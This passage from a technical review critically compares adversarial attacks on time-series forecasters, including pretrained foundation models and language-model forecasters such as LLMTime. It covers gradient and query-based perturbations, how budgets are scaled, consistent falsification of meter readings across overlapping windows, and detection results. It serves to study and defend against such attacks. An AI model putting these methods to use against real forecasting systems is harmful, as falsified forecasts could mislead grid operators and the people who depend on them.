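When $m$ is 0.8, a perfect forecast would score 0.08 in the table of distances, which is better than Fre-CW achieved on any dataset. The attacker needs the true future to construct the target, and the attack in effect uses small changes to the window to give the forecaster some of that information. The experiment shows that an optimiser can steer PatchTST and DLinear towards a given curve within a budget of 0.25, but not that this harms anyone who relies on the forecast.

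A target further from the truth would be a better test. With a shift of 100%, as Govindarajulu and colleagues use, instead of 10%, the target would be 0.8 from the truth on average when $m$ is 0.8. The attacker also wouldn't need to know the future if the target were built from the clean forecast, as it is in their work and in the electricity attacks of Dang-Nhu and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues also claim that Fre-CW is stealthier, but they did not test this with a detector or human observers. Their evidence is a plot of one sequence from ETTh2, in which the window altered by Fre-CW has fewer "burrs" than the one altered by the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack.

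### Choosing a tolerance around the target

A smaller distance to the target does not by itself show whether the attack succeeded in any of these experiments. The DRS doesn't show this either, because it depends only on the ratio of two distances. It is 0.37 both when the distance falls from 4 to 2 and when it falls from 0.04 to 0.02, though the forecast ends up near the target only in the second case.

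A researcher can restore a yes-or-no criterion by fixing a tolerance $\rho$ and counting the attack as successful when

$$\text{MAE}(\hat y_{adv},\, y') \le \rho.$$

Fre-CW's average distance on ETTm1 meets the criterion with $\rho = 0.2$ but not with $\rho = 0.15$. However, the target is only about 0.08 from the truth, so a tolerance of 0.2 would also count a perfect forecast as a successful attack. To rule this out, $\rho$ has to be smaller than the distance between the target and the truth. At 0.07, none of the average distances in the table would pass. The clean forecast must also lie outside the tolerance, or it would count as a success without any attack.

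Fixing the tolerance $\rho$ also lets us pose the minimum-norm problem again, provided the target is within reach. The user's decision may determine the tolerance, as in the buy-or-sell rule. For electricity, Dang-Nhu and colleagues plot the share of windows against the size of the underestimate, so readers can choose their own tolerance. A grid operator who can't cope with a forecast 20% too low can see from the plot that a budget of 1.0 produces such an underestimate in 70% of windows.

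## Where borrowed attacks work once the loss is replaced

Several teams have made forecasting models much less accurate by replacing cross-entropy with a regression loss and leaving the rest of FGSM, BIM or PGD almost unchanged. These results are the obvious reply to Feng and colleagues, who object that most attacks on forecasters take their design from work on images, and that few researchers have studied what is specific to time series.

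The reply contains two claims. The first is that following the gradient of a forecaster's loss within a perturbation budget leads to inputs that the model handles badly. The second is that a real attacker could find such inputs, get them into the data and escape notice. The experiments support the first claim far better than the second.

### The first transfers

Nguyen and Raff trained small networks, each with one hidden layer, on six prediction tasks with tabular data. With the budget of 0.1 described earlier, the mean squared errors, averaged over six training runs without any defence, were:

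| Quantity predicted | Inputs | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 13 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 3.3 |
| Murders per community | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 1.1 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 384 | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 5.5 |
| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 4.8 |
| Decay of a ship's compressor | 16 | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 51 |
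| Decay of a ship's turbine | 16 | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 95 |

On the malware scores, which run from 0 to 1, PGD raised the root mean squared error from 0.26 to 0.57. The ratios for the ship models are extreme partly because their clean errors were tiny. The murder model was poor even before the attack, with a clean MSE of 1,840, compared with 252 for the same network trained with Nguyen and Raff's own defence.

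PGD's ten steps added little to FGSM's single step except on the malware data. The linear argument behind FGSM predicts such a small gain. If a model with one output is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, the signs of its slopes stay the same, so one full step is close to the best attack.

A defence designed for classifiers also clearly reduced the error under PGD on three of the six tasks, for example from 48.9 to 37.3 on house prices. It penalises the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, which is the dual norm for a maximum-norm budget. Nguyen and Raff's defence, which uses the nearest neighbour to set how much the output may change, reduced the house-price error to 25.0 and gave the lowest error under attack on five tasks.

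Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, applied FGSM and BIM to forecasters. One set of models predicted a household's power use in the next hour from 14 hours of electricity data with seven variables. Another predicted Google's opening share price the next day from 60 days of share prices and trading volumes. Each set had a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU. The perturbation budget was 0.2 on normalised data, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, so an input value changed by the full 0.2 only if every step went in the same direction.

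Mode and Hoque also tried perturbations computed for one network on the other two. The table gives the rise in the root of the MSE, for direct attacks and for those computed on the CNN:

| Data and model | FGSM | BIM | FGSM from the CNN | BIM from the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | | |
| Power, LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| Power, GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 10.8% | 18.1% |
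| Shares, CNN | 16.0% | 35.2% | | |
| Shares, LSTM | 12.9% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 24.1% |
| Shares, GRU | 13.1% | 28.9% | 16.2% | 23.4% |

BIM was stronger than FGSM in every row, as it had been on photographs. Attacks also transferred between models in every combination. The weakest transfer, an FGSM attack built on the GRU and applied to the LSTM on power data, still raised the error by 6.6%.

Oddly, on the share data, FGSM perturbations computed for the CNN raised the recurrent networks' error more than perturbations computed from their own gradients. Perhaps a single step of 0.2 is too large for the gradient at the starting point to be reliable. This would be consistent with Mode and Hoque's finding that a larger budget strengthened BIM but had little effect on FGSM. Or the recurrent networks may forecast badly after almost any change of that size. A comparison with random noise would have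 helped to show which explanation is right, but Mode and Hoque didn't make one.

The formal definition of an attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the forecast fits forecasting models poorly, but FGSM and BIM still make forecasts less accurate.

It is less clear that the damage reveals a defect in the models. In the example Mode and Hoque give for the share data, BIM raised the CNN's normalised forecast from 0.781 to 0.975, a shift of 0.194. If an attacker raised the last price by 0.2, a forecaster that simply repeats that price would raise its forecast by 0.2 too. The CNN's forecast therefore moved no further than this simple forecaster's would have, assuming that Mode and Hoque normalised input prices and forecasts in the same way. Nguyen and Raff's objection that a good forecast ought to follow its input applies fully here.

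### Large pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters, pretrained on many datasets, that can predict a new series without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tests six of them on eight datasets, with windows of 128 readings. The attack budget limits the share of readings the attacker may alter, which ranges from a quarter to all of them, and the size of each change, which scales with the window's variance. By default the attacker alters the latest readings, because the gradients are usually largest there.

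PGD ran for 300 steps. The study also used two black-box attacks from image classification, SimBA and zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient by slightly changing one reading at a time. ZOO was the weakest of the three. Its 500-query limit allows fewer than four complete gradient estimates for a 128-reading window.

The first two columns of results below give the range of the relative error deviation over the eight datasets, where 1 means the attack doubled the error. The last two columns give targeted results for PGD, where the score is instead the share of the distance to the target that the attack removed. A negative score means the attack moved the forecast away from the target.

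| Forecaster | Untargeted PGD | Untargeted SimBA | Target: half the forecast | Target: shift the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 | −0.13 | −3.76 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 | −0.76 | −6.16 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Chronos | | 0.05 to 1.11 | | |
| TabPFN-TS | | 0.52 to 2.50 | | |

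The results for TimesFM are the best evidence that PGD carries over to forecasting. On electricity data, the model's clean NMAE was 0.27 and the deviation was 27.25, so the average error rose by about seven times the average true value. An operator who looked at the forecast would probably notice an error that large.

The claim about optimisation doesn't extend to the blank cells. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins and treat them as tokens, so PGD has no usable gradient from the forecast back to the readings. Replacing the loss doesn't fix this, and the attacker has to query the model instead.

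TimeMoE seems to resist PGD, but SimBA, which doesn't use gradients, did more damage on all eight datasets. The low PGD scores for TimeMoE therefore overstate its robustness. The study suggests that the gate TimeMoE uses to select sub-networks for each input disrupts the gradient. UniTS held up well against SimBA. The study attributes this to pretraining on several tasks but didn't isolate that factor.

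The targeted attacks worked on TimesFM and Moirai when the target changed the whole curve, but did much worse when it changed only part of the forecast. The study suggests that the models smooth over their context, which makes it hard to move one stretch of the forecast without moving the rest.

The choice of error measure may also have contributed. Suppose the target raises the last quarter of the forecast by 1, but the attacker can only move the whole curve. The initial distance to the target is 0.25 in both MSE and MAE. Raising the whole curve by 0.25 lowers the MSE to 0.1875 but raises the MAE to 0.375. An attacker who minimises MSE therefore succeeds by that measure, but gets −0.5 on a score based on absolute errors.

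This mismatch can't explain a score of −6.16. If the MSE is no higher than at the start, the MAE in the example can at most double, which gives a score of −1. An attacker can always score 0 by leaving the input window unchanged. The large negative scores therefore suggest that PGD overshot and the software kept its last perturbation instead of its best one. These scores are weak evidence that UniTS and TimeMoE can resist a careful attacker.

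Longer windows made the forecasts more accurate and the attacks stronger. With half the readings altered, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The attacker could then alter 256 readings instead of 64, which again fits the argument that many small changes add up. Larger models were mostly more vulnerable to PGD, although the 200-million-parameter TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter version. Under SimBA, model size made no consistent difference.

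The study has no noise baseline, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from careful optimisation. *TS-Fault* (2026) suggests that large errors can occur without it. It tests 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, which disturb features such as periodicity or the way variables move together, and which weren't chosen to fool a particular model. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the better models on clean data, with MSEs of 0.516, 0.613 and 0.682, but under faults their MSEs rose by 162, 165 and 152, the three largest rises.

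These faults are much cruder than a small perturbation, and the models rank differently under them than under the attacks. Chronos did about as badly as TimesFM under faults but much better under SimBA. Still, large pretrained forecasters can clearly fail without an attacker, so an attack's damage can be attributed to its design only if it exceeds a baseline.

### Forecasters that only answer queries

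Liu and colleagues did include that baseline. Their attacker has only black-box access and knows neither the training data nor the true future values. As printed, the attack queries the model only twice per window, once with the random signal described earlier and once without it.

On ETTh1 the attack only modestly outperformed noise of the same size, but the gap was much wider on some other data. These are the MSEs for the largest effects:

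| Data and forecaster | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul traffic, LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| Istanbul traffic, LLMTime with Mistral | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| Exchange rates, TimeGPT | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |

Across eight forecasters and five datasets, the attack produced a higher MSE than noise in 34 of 40 cases and a lower MSE in four, with the remaining two equal to the printed precision. The attack produced a higher MAE in 37 cases. So the direction of the perturbation usually matters, even when the attacker has learned it from a single trial.

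The jump on traffic data is larger than one would expect from an attack that only picks the better sign of a random pattern. LLMTime writes the readings as strings of digits for a language model to continue, so a small change in a number can alter the text abruptly, which might explain the jump. But Liu and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, and some of the differences could be chance. In one case, with GPT-3.5 on ETTh2, noise even lowered the MAE from 0.372 to 0.342.

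They conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than the two conventional networks they tested, iTransformer and TimesNet. The results for LLMTime with GPT-4 support this, since its MAE rose by a larger percentage than either network's on all five datasets. The results for TimeGPT are mixed. Its MAE rose by 51% on exchange rates, far more than either network's, but by less than either network's on ETTh1 and the traffic data. These figures may not hold for newer language models.

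### From a working optimiser to a plausible attacker

All four studies report damage against the true values, except that the foundation-model study scores targeted attacks by distance to the target. They differ in what they give the attacker:

| Work | Access to the model | Attacker uses the true answer | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Raff | full | yes | no |
| Mode and Hoque | full, or through another model | yes | no |
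| *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* | full, or queries only | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | queries only | no | yes |

Full access is a reasonable assumption for only some forecasters. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* considers query access the realistic case for commercial models such as TimeGPT, which customers can use only through an online interface. But anyone can download the weights of an open model such as TimesFM, the model that PGD damaged most, and a utility's own fine-tuned copy could leak or be accessible to staff.

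The assumption that the attacker knows the true answer is harder to defend. The two early studies depend on it, but the two later ones show that an attacker does not need this knowledge. The later studies are therefore stronger evidence of a real threat, even though Liu and colleagues often report smaller effects.

An attacker also has to get the altered values into the data. For energy forecasts, plausible routes include the smart meters, sensors, control systems and outside data feeds listed in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*. The paper also cites field evidence of weaknesses that let outsiders falsify measurements from solar and battery inverters. This evidence does not show that one person could alter every reading in a window. The attacks also treat each window separately, even though overlapping windows share readings.

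*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker, who can query the forecaster and controls some of the meters, but not the forecasting system itself. The difference matters most when a forecaster reads the total of many meters. With 1,000 similar households, an attacker who controls 20 meters and falsifies each by 50% changes the total by 1%, half the perturbation that Liu and colleagues used.

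None of the four studies tested whether a detector would notice the altered series. Mode and Hoque call BIM stealthy because its curves lie close to the originals in their plots. Liu and colleagues chose 2% of the mean as a compromise between damage and visibility, but didn't test visibility. Shi and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' attack against TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM on energy data, and the best version of Shi and colleagues' detector reached an F1 score above 0.91 on every dataset, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms.

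## How large a perturbation is, and the overlap of windows

Every pixel in an image has the same lowest and highest value, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a tenth of the distance from black to white in any image. A time series has no such fixed range. An electricity meter can count in watts or megawatts, and a share price can double. Applying $\varepsilon$ to a time series therefore requires choosing a scale first, and published attacks on forecasters use very different scales.

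### Four scales for the same budget

Suppose a thermometer gives five readings: 2, 0, 3, 6 and 4 degrees Celsius. Their mean is 3, their range 6, their variance 4 and their standard deviation 2. The table shows how far four rules let an attacker move the readings when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The last column repeats the calculation with the readings in Fahrenheit and converts the result back to Celsius.

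| The budget is 0.1 times | Allowed change, °C | Allowed change if the data are in Fahrenheit, °C |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the range | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| each reading | 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.2 |
| the variance | 0.4 | 0.72 |

Feng and colleagues set a budget of 0.25 on normalised data, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. The physical change this allows is the same whatever unit the data are measured in. But the standard deviation normally comes from the training data, and a series can change afterwards. If a household has since bought an electric car and its consumption now varies twice as much, the same budget is half as large relative to that variation.

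Tokgoz and colleagues scale their data to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum of the readings on which they first train the forecaster. A budget set as a share of the range doesn't depend on the unit either, but a single extreme reading can determine it. If a faulty sensor recorded 60 degrees once in a year of hourly readings like these, the range and the budget would both grow tenfold, while the standard deviation would rise only from 2 to about 2.1.

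Su and colleagues allow each reading to change by up to 10% of its own size, so an attacker can't change a reading of zero, and the budget depends on where the scale has its zero. In kelvin, the same rule would let the attacker move every one of these temperatures by about 27 degrees. Standardising the data moves the zero to the mean. The five readings become $-0.5$, $-1.5$, 0, 1.5 and 0.5, and 10% of each corresponds to 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.1 degrees. The attacker can now change the reading of 0 degrees, but not the reading of 3 degrees, which equals the mean.

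Su and colleagues don't say whether their 10% applies to raw or standardised values. If temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, then 10% of a raw reading of 20 is 2 degrees, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the 10% applies to standardised values that follow a bell curve, the average budget is about 0.08 standard deviations. Their budget may therefore be larger or much smaller than the 0.25 of Feng and colleagues, so the damage the two papers report is hard to compare.

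*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the variance of the window, which is an odd choice because the variance is in squared units. For electricity demand with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows changes of 0.4 megawatts, a fifth of the standard deviation. If the same data is in kilowatts, the variance is 4,000,000 and the allowed change is 400,000 kilowatts, or 200 standard deviations. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead would allow the same change in either unit.

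The study applies its perturbations to raw inputs, so the unit would matter unless the data had a variance near 1. Comparisons between models on the same dataset are unaffected, because every model faces the same budget. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable, because an attack could look stronger on one dataset only because that dataset's numbers are larger. PGD takes 300 steps of 0.05, so it can move a reading by at most 15. The attack could therefore never use its whole budget on data with a large variance, unless the software rescaled the steps too.

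### How many readings change

Even with a sensible scale, a limit on the change to each reading does not restrict how many readings the attacker may alter, so the study of foundation models also limits the share of readings altered. A single Euclidean limit would combine the size and number of changes. Changing all 96 readings of a window by 0.1 (a wide attack) gives a Euclidean norm of 0.98, and so does changing 24 readings by 0.2 (a narrow attack). If a linear forecaster gives every reading a weight of 0.05, the wide attack can shift the forecast by 0.48 and the narrow one by 0.24. If the forecaster instead gives the latest 24 readings a weight of 0.2 each and ignores the rest, the narrow attack can shift the forecast by 0.96 and the wide one by 0.48.

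Real forecasters seem to lie between these extremes. The latest readings usually have the steepest gradients, but for the forecaster Moirai some positions in the window were sensitive on every dataset. The study suggests that this comes from how Moirai cuts its input into patches.

### Adding up many small changes

Feng and colleagues argue that time series are harder to attack than images because they have fewer dimensions and degrees of freedom. The linear model behind FGSM gives this argument some support. The largest shift in that model's output is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ if the size of the weights is fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, about 1,570 times as many as a 96-step window of one variable.

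But researchers usually start a network with smaller random weights when it has more inputs, so that its outputs don't grow with the number of inputs. If a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$, the sizes of $n$ weights add up to about $\sqrt n$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the gradients of many standard networks follow this square-root rule before training. By that rule, the image would give an attacker about 40 times as much leverage as the window.

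Experiments on trained image classifiers are consistent with this. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of inputs but not what the picture shows. Attacks needed less distortion to reach a fixed success rate as the resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong label took slightly more distortion, and this difference also shrank at higher resolutions.

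It is not settled why small perturbations fool image classifiers. One family of theories relies on geometry. In a space with many dimensions, most points in a region that fills less than half the space lie close to its edge. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy much smaller parts of the space than these theories assume. The geometric argument also needs classes with edges, so unlike the argument about sums of weights, it wouldn't apply directly to forecasters.

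### When a few readings give more leverage

What counts is the sum of the absolute weights, and a forecaster with few inputs can have a large one. Take four simple ways to forecast a value 96 steps ahead:

| Forecast | Readings used | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | 1 | 1 |
| The average of the window | 96 | 1 |
| A line through the last two readings | 2 | 193 |
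| A line of best fit through the window | 96 | 4.5 |

With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the average by only 0.1, even by changing all 96 readings. The line through the last two readings gives the forecast $97x_{96} - 96x_{95}$, so raising the last reading by 0.1 and lowering the one before it by 0.1 shifts the forecast by 19.3. The line of best fit uses all 96 readings, but an attacker can shift its forecast by only 0.45 because the fit averages out much of the perturbation.

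In all four cases the weights add up to 1, since a forecast should rise by one degree if every reading does. If no weight is negative, the absolute weights also add up to 1, and a longer window gives the attacker no extra leverage. The attacker gains extra leverage when a forecaster relies on differences between readings, as it must to follow a trend.

Many series also have more than one variable. The electricity data that Feng and colleagues use have 321 variables, so a window of 96 steps holds 30,816 readings, about as many as the input values in a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. An attacker can combine changes to all of these readings only if the forecaster uses the readings of one variable to forecast the others.

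Experiments on window length appear to give conflicting results. For pretrained forecasters, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings made PGD much stronger (see the previous section). But when Su and colleagues lengthened SegRNN's window on ETTh1 from 48 to 120 readings, the MSE under attack fell. They think the extra context makes the forecaster more stable.

The two experiments measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of having more inputs. In the study of pretrained forecasters, a longer window let the attacker alter more readings. It may also have allowed larger changes to each, because the budget rises with the variance of the series, and the variance of a drifting series tends to rise with the length of the window. Su and colleagues plot the error under attack, which could fall because a longer window lowers the clean error.

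### One reading in many windows

A forecaster that makes a new forecast every hour from the last 96 hourly readings uses each reading in 96 overlapping windows, whereas an image classifier processes each photograph once. The attacks borrowed from image classification treat each window separately, so they can change the same reading in 96 different ways, although the meter's record can hold only one value for it.

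The conflict appears even in the earlier forecaster with weights $(0.2, -0.3, 1.1)$. Suppose an attacker wants to lower every forecast. Each new reading enters the window as the latest of three, then becomes the middle one, then the oldest.

| Position of the reading | Weight | Change that lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 1.1 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Middle | $-0.3$ | $+\varepsilon$ |
| Oldest | 0.2 | $-\varepsilon$ |

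An attacker who could give the same reading a different value in each window would lower every forecast by $1.6\varepsilon$. If each reading must keep one value across all windows, the best plan is to lower every reading by $\varepsilon$, which lowers each forecast by $(0.2 - 0.3 + 1.1)\varepsilon = 1.0\varepsilon$. The consistency requirement therefore reduces the attack's effect by more than a third.

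Whether an attacker has to be consistent across overlapping windows depends on where the attack takes place. Someone who falsifies a meter reading before it reaches the database puts the same false value into every later forecast that uses it. Someone who intercepts each request to an online forecasting service could rewrite the whole window every time. How often forecasts are made also matters. A utility that forecasts once a day from four days of hourly data uses each reading four times, and one that forecasts every four days uses it once.

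The attack of Tokgoz and colleagues raises the same difficulty in a different form. It runs while the data arrive and perturbs the forecaster's input only at selected time steps. If it perturbs a whole window but not the next one, the readings the two windows share are false for the first forecast and true again for the second.

### One perturbation per reading

Su and colleagues build consistency into their definition of the attack. In a "temporally unified adversarial perturbation", each reading $v_t$ gets a single change $p_t$, which is the same in every window that contains it and satisfies $|p_t| \le \varepsilon|v_t|$. To choose $p_t$, they add up the gradients from all those windows:

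$$g_t = \sum_{i:\, v_t \in x_i} \frac{\partial\, \text{MSE}(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)}{\partial v_t'}.$$

Here $x_i'$ is window $i$ with its current perturbations, and $y_i$ is its true continuation. If raising a reading would increase the error in 60 windows and lowering it would increase the error in 36, the sum depends on how strongly each window's error would respond as well as on these counts.

One pass of backpropagation through a window gives the gradients for all its readings, so Su and colleagues compute one set of gradients per window, store them, and add up the entries that belong to the same reading. This takes about as much computation as PGD. Treating the readings one at a time would be slow, because each needs a gradient from up to 96 windows. They repeat the procedure ten times with momentum, so each step follows a running total of the gradients. They call the full method MI-TGAM.

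The printed update multiplies the gradient's sign by $v_t$ instead of $|v_t|$. For a negative reading, this would move the value in the direction that lowers the error. About half of standardised readings are negative, so the software presumably used the absolute value, unless it was run on raw data with few negative values.

### What consistency costs

Su and colleagues tested the method on four forecasters with different designs: FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. With the 10% budget and full access to the model, the average rises in MSE were:

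| Attack | ETTh1 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| BIM | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| MI-TGAM | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |

MI-TGAM raised errors the most on every dataset and for every model. Its high average increase on the electricity data is largely due to iTransformer, whose MSE rose by 55.6%, compared with about 19% for the other three models together. On the traffic data, PGD lowered SegRNN's MSE by 0.8%, while MI-TGAM raised it by 4.0%. Su and colleagues say that only MI-TGAM consistently raised the errors of all models, but their table shows that FGSM and BIM did too, though by only 0.3% for SegRNN on traffic.

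The comparison favours MI-TGAM because Su and colleagues made the other attacks consistent by picking at random among the conflicting values. In the three-weight example, a random pick gives $-\varepsilon$ two times out of three and $+\varepsilon$ otherwise, which averages $-\varepsilon/3$. The forecasts then fall by $0.33\varepsilon$ on average, compared with $1.0\varepsilon$ for the best consistent plan.

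A borrowed attack could be stronger if the attacker used the sign found in most windows, or kept the value computed when the reading first arrived. Either would give the full $1.0\varepsilon$ in the example. Su and colleagues tested neither, so part of the gap between FGSM and MI-TGAM may come from the random choice rather than FGSM itself. In a test on SegRNN, MI-TGAM was nearly as strong after one step as after ten, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from adding up the gradients.

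PGD is also limited by its step size. It starts each reading at a random offset between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and then takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so it can move the reading at most $\varepsilon$ from that starting point. A reading that starts at the wrong edge can only get back to its original value. If the gradient's sign never changes, PGD's final perturbation averages $0.75\varepsilon$, whereas BIM starts at zero and reaches the full $\varepsilon$. PGD's average rises were between 61% and 73% of BIM's, about what one would expect from this alone. Larger steps would probably have removed most of the difference.

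For one forecaster, TimesNet on traffic data, Su and colleagues also ran the attacks without the consistency rule. The rises in MSE were:

| Attack | Separate change in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ATSG | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| MI-TGAM | | 15.5% |

FGSM nearly doubled the error without the rule. The random pick accounts for some of the fall in the FGSM row, but the largest rise any method achieved with one value per reading was 15.5%, less than a fifth of FGSM's rise without the rule. Even that came from the method designed for the rule. Results computed window by window may therefore greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who falsifies a meter. However, this test covered only one model and one dataset, and a better search might find consistent perturbations that do more damage.

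The rule weakened attacks much less when the perturbations came from a different model. Without it, FGSM perturbations computed on TimesNet raised the MSE of the other three models by only 0.2% on average, so there was little effect to reduce. Under the rule, MI-TGAM raised the MSE across all pairs of models by an average of 6.5% on ETTh1, 8.0% on electricity and 2.1% on traffic, compared with 4.3%, 4.4% and 0.6% for FGSM. But no perturbation from another model raised SegRNN's MSE on the traffic data, even with MI-TGAM.

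### Information from the future

Su and colleagues motivate their rule by pointing out that nobody can change a reading once it is recorded. The output of their method meets this constraint, but the method uses later readings to choose the perturbations. The gradients for a reading at time $t$ come from all the windows that contain it, the last of which ends at $t + 95$. Calculating that window's error requires the true values up to $t + 191$. With hourly data, the attacker would have to know the next eight days of readings to falsify the one that arrives now.

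The results are therefore best read as an estimate of what consistent perturbations could do in hindsight. Su and colleagues did not test a version that uses only past readings.

A live attacker can estimate the missing readings instead. Joe, Shin and Hamm, in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022), attack networks that give an output at every time step and carry a hidden state, a running summary of past inputs, from one step to the next. The attacker can change only the current input, but the change also affects later outputs through the hidden state. The attacker therefore picks the current perturbation $\delta_t$ to minimise

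$$\ell_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+K} \ell_i\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance between the network's output at step $i$ and the output the attacker wants. Since the attacker chooses the wanted outputs, the true ones aren't needed. The expectation covers the possible future inputs up to $K$ steps ahead. At each step the attacker plans perturbations for the whole stretch with a version of PGD, uses only the first one, and plans again when the next input arrives.

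Joe and colleagues compare four attackers that differ only in their view of the future:

| Attacker | Future inputs |
|---|---|
| Greedy | ignored |
| IID | drawn at random from past data |
| Predictive | predicted by a second trained network |
| Clairvoyant | known exactly |

They tested the attackers on four classification and two regression tasks, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1. On the classification tasks, at the largest budgets, the predictive attacker reached 98% of the clairvoyant attacker's success rate on average, and did 38% better than the greedy one. Using random past inputs gave 93% of the predictive attacker's performance.

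The linear case helps explain why random inputs are nearly as useful as predictions. In a linear forecaster, the effect of changing a reading doesn't depend on the readings that follow. The latest reading in the three-weight example affects the next three forecasts with weights of 1.1, $-0.3$ and 0.2, whatever the later values are. An attacker who wants to push the forecasts down therefore needs to know the model but not the future. Predictions can still help, because networks aren't linear and an attacker who wants to maximise the MSE also needs to know which way the forecasts already err.

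Bad predictions can also weaken the attack. When Joe and colleagues mixed the predicted inputs with 40% random noise, the attack still outperformed the greedy attack on most tasks. But on a task that identifies people by how they walk, its success rate fell from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%. The noise mattered less on a regression task, steering a car from camera images, where the mean squared distance to the target steering angles was 0.35 with clean predictions, 0.37 with noisy ones and 0.41 for the greedy attack.

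The steering attack was too slow to use in practice, since each perturbation took 0.25 seconds to compute and a new camera image arrives about every 0.03 seconds. Attacks on slower series have far more time, as with a building's electricity use, where readings were ten minutes apart and the attack needed 0.05 seconds.

Neither regression task required a forecast of many future steps, so the 98% may not hold for a 96-step forecaster. The idea still applies because a falsified reading stays in the next 95 windows, just as a perturbation persists in a hidden state. The attacker could add up gradients over predicted windows, as Su and colleagues do over real ones, and steer the model toward a chosen forecast instead of away from the true one. Leaving out the most distant windows might work better, because Joe and colleagues found that looking further ahead helped only up to a point, after which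 errors in the predicted inputs weakened the attack.

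## What makes an altered series noticeable

An altered photograph goes unnoticed if people still see in it what they saw before. For Balda and colleagues, this means that the oracle classifier, their ideal observer, has to keep its label. If the oracle gives class $l$ the score $g_l$, and the original image belongs to class $k$, a perturbation $\delta$ is undetectable as long as

$$g_k(x+\delta) - \max_{l \neq k} g_l(x+\delta) > 0.$$

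An altered series becomes noticeable when the change is large enough for a person to see. This threshold is like a classifier's margin, which is the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction. In practice, attackers keep the norm of the perturbation small as a proxy for staying below the threshold.

With images, researchers can ask people to look at altered copies to test whether perturbation size is a good stand-in for noticeability. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 203 participants looked at 5,355 handwritten digits, altered to varying degrees, and named 95% of them correctly. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a harder test, in which 26 volunteers saw portraits next to altered copies and had to say which was altered or whether the two were the same. When no pixel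 value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, they were right 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three answers.

Only the first of these experiments tests the oracle's condition. A digit covered in grey specks would still be readable, but anyone could see that it had been altered.

### An ideal observer for a series

People can't identify the correct forecast from a chart of past demand the way they can read a digit in an image. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Time series adversarial attacks* that human judgement is rarely a gold standard even for classifying series. They instead gave each altered series the label of the most similar series in the data, measuring similarity by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses the time axis to line two series up before comparing them. On most of about twenty datasets,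 the majority of altered series kept their label. On three datasets, every altered series ended up in a single class, so the attack may have changed the true class of some series.

For a forecaster, the natural oracle is the best possible forecast $f^*$, and the condition would require $f^*(x+\delta)$ to stay close to $f^*(x)$. But $f^*$ is unknown and, as Nguyen and Raff objected, it should change when the readings change.

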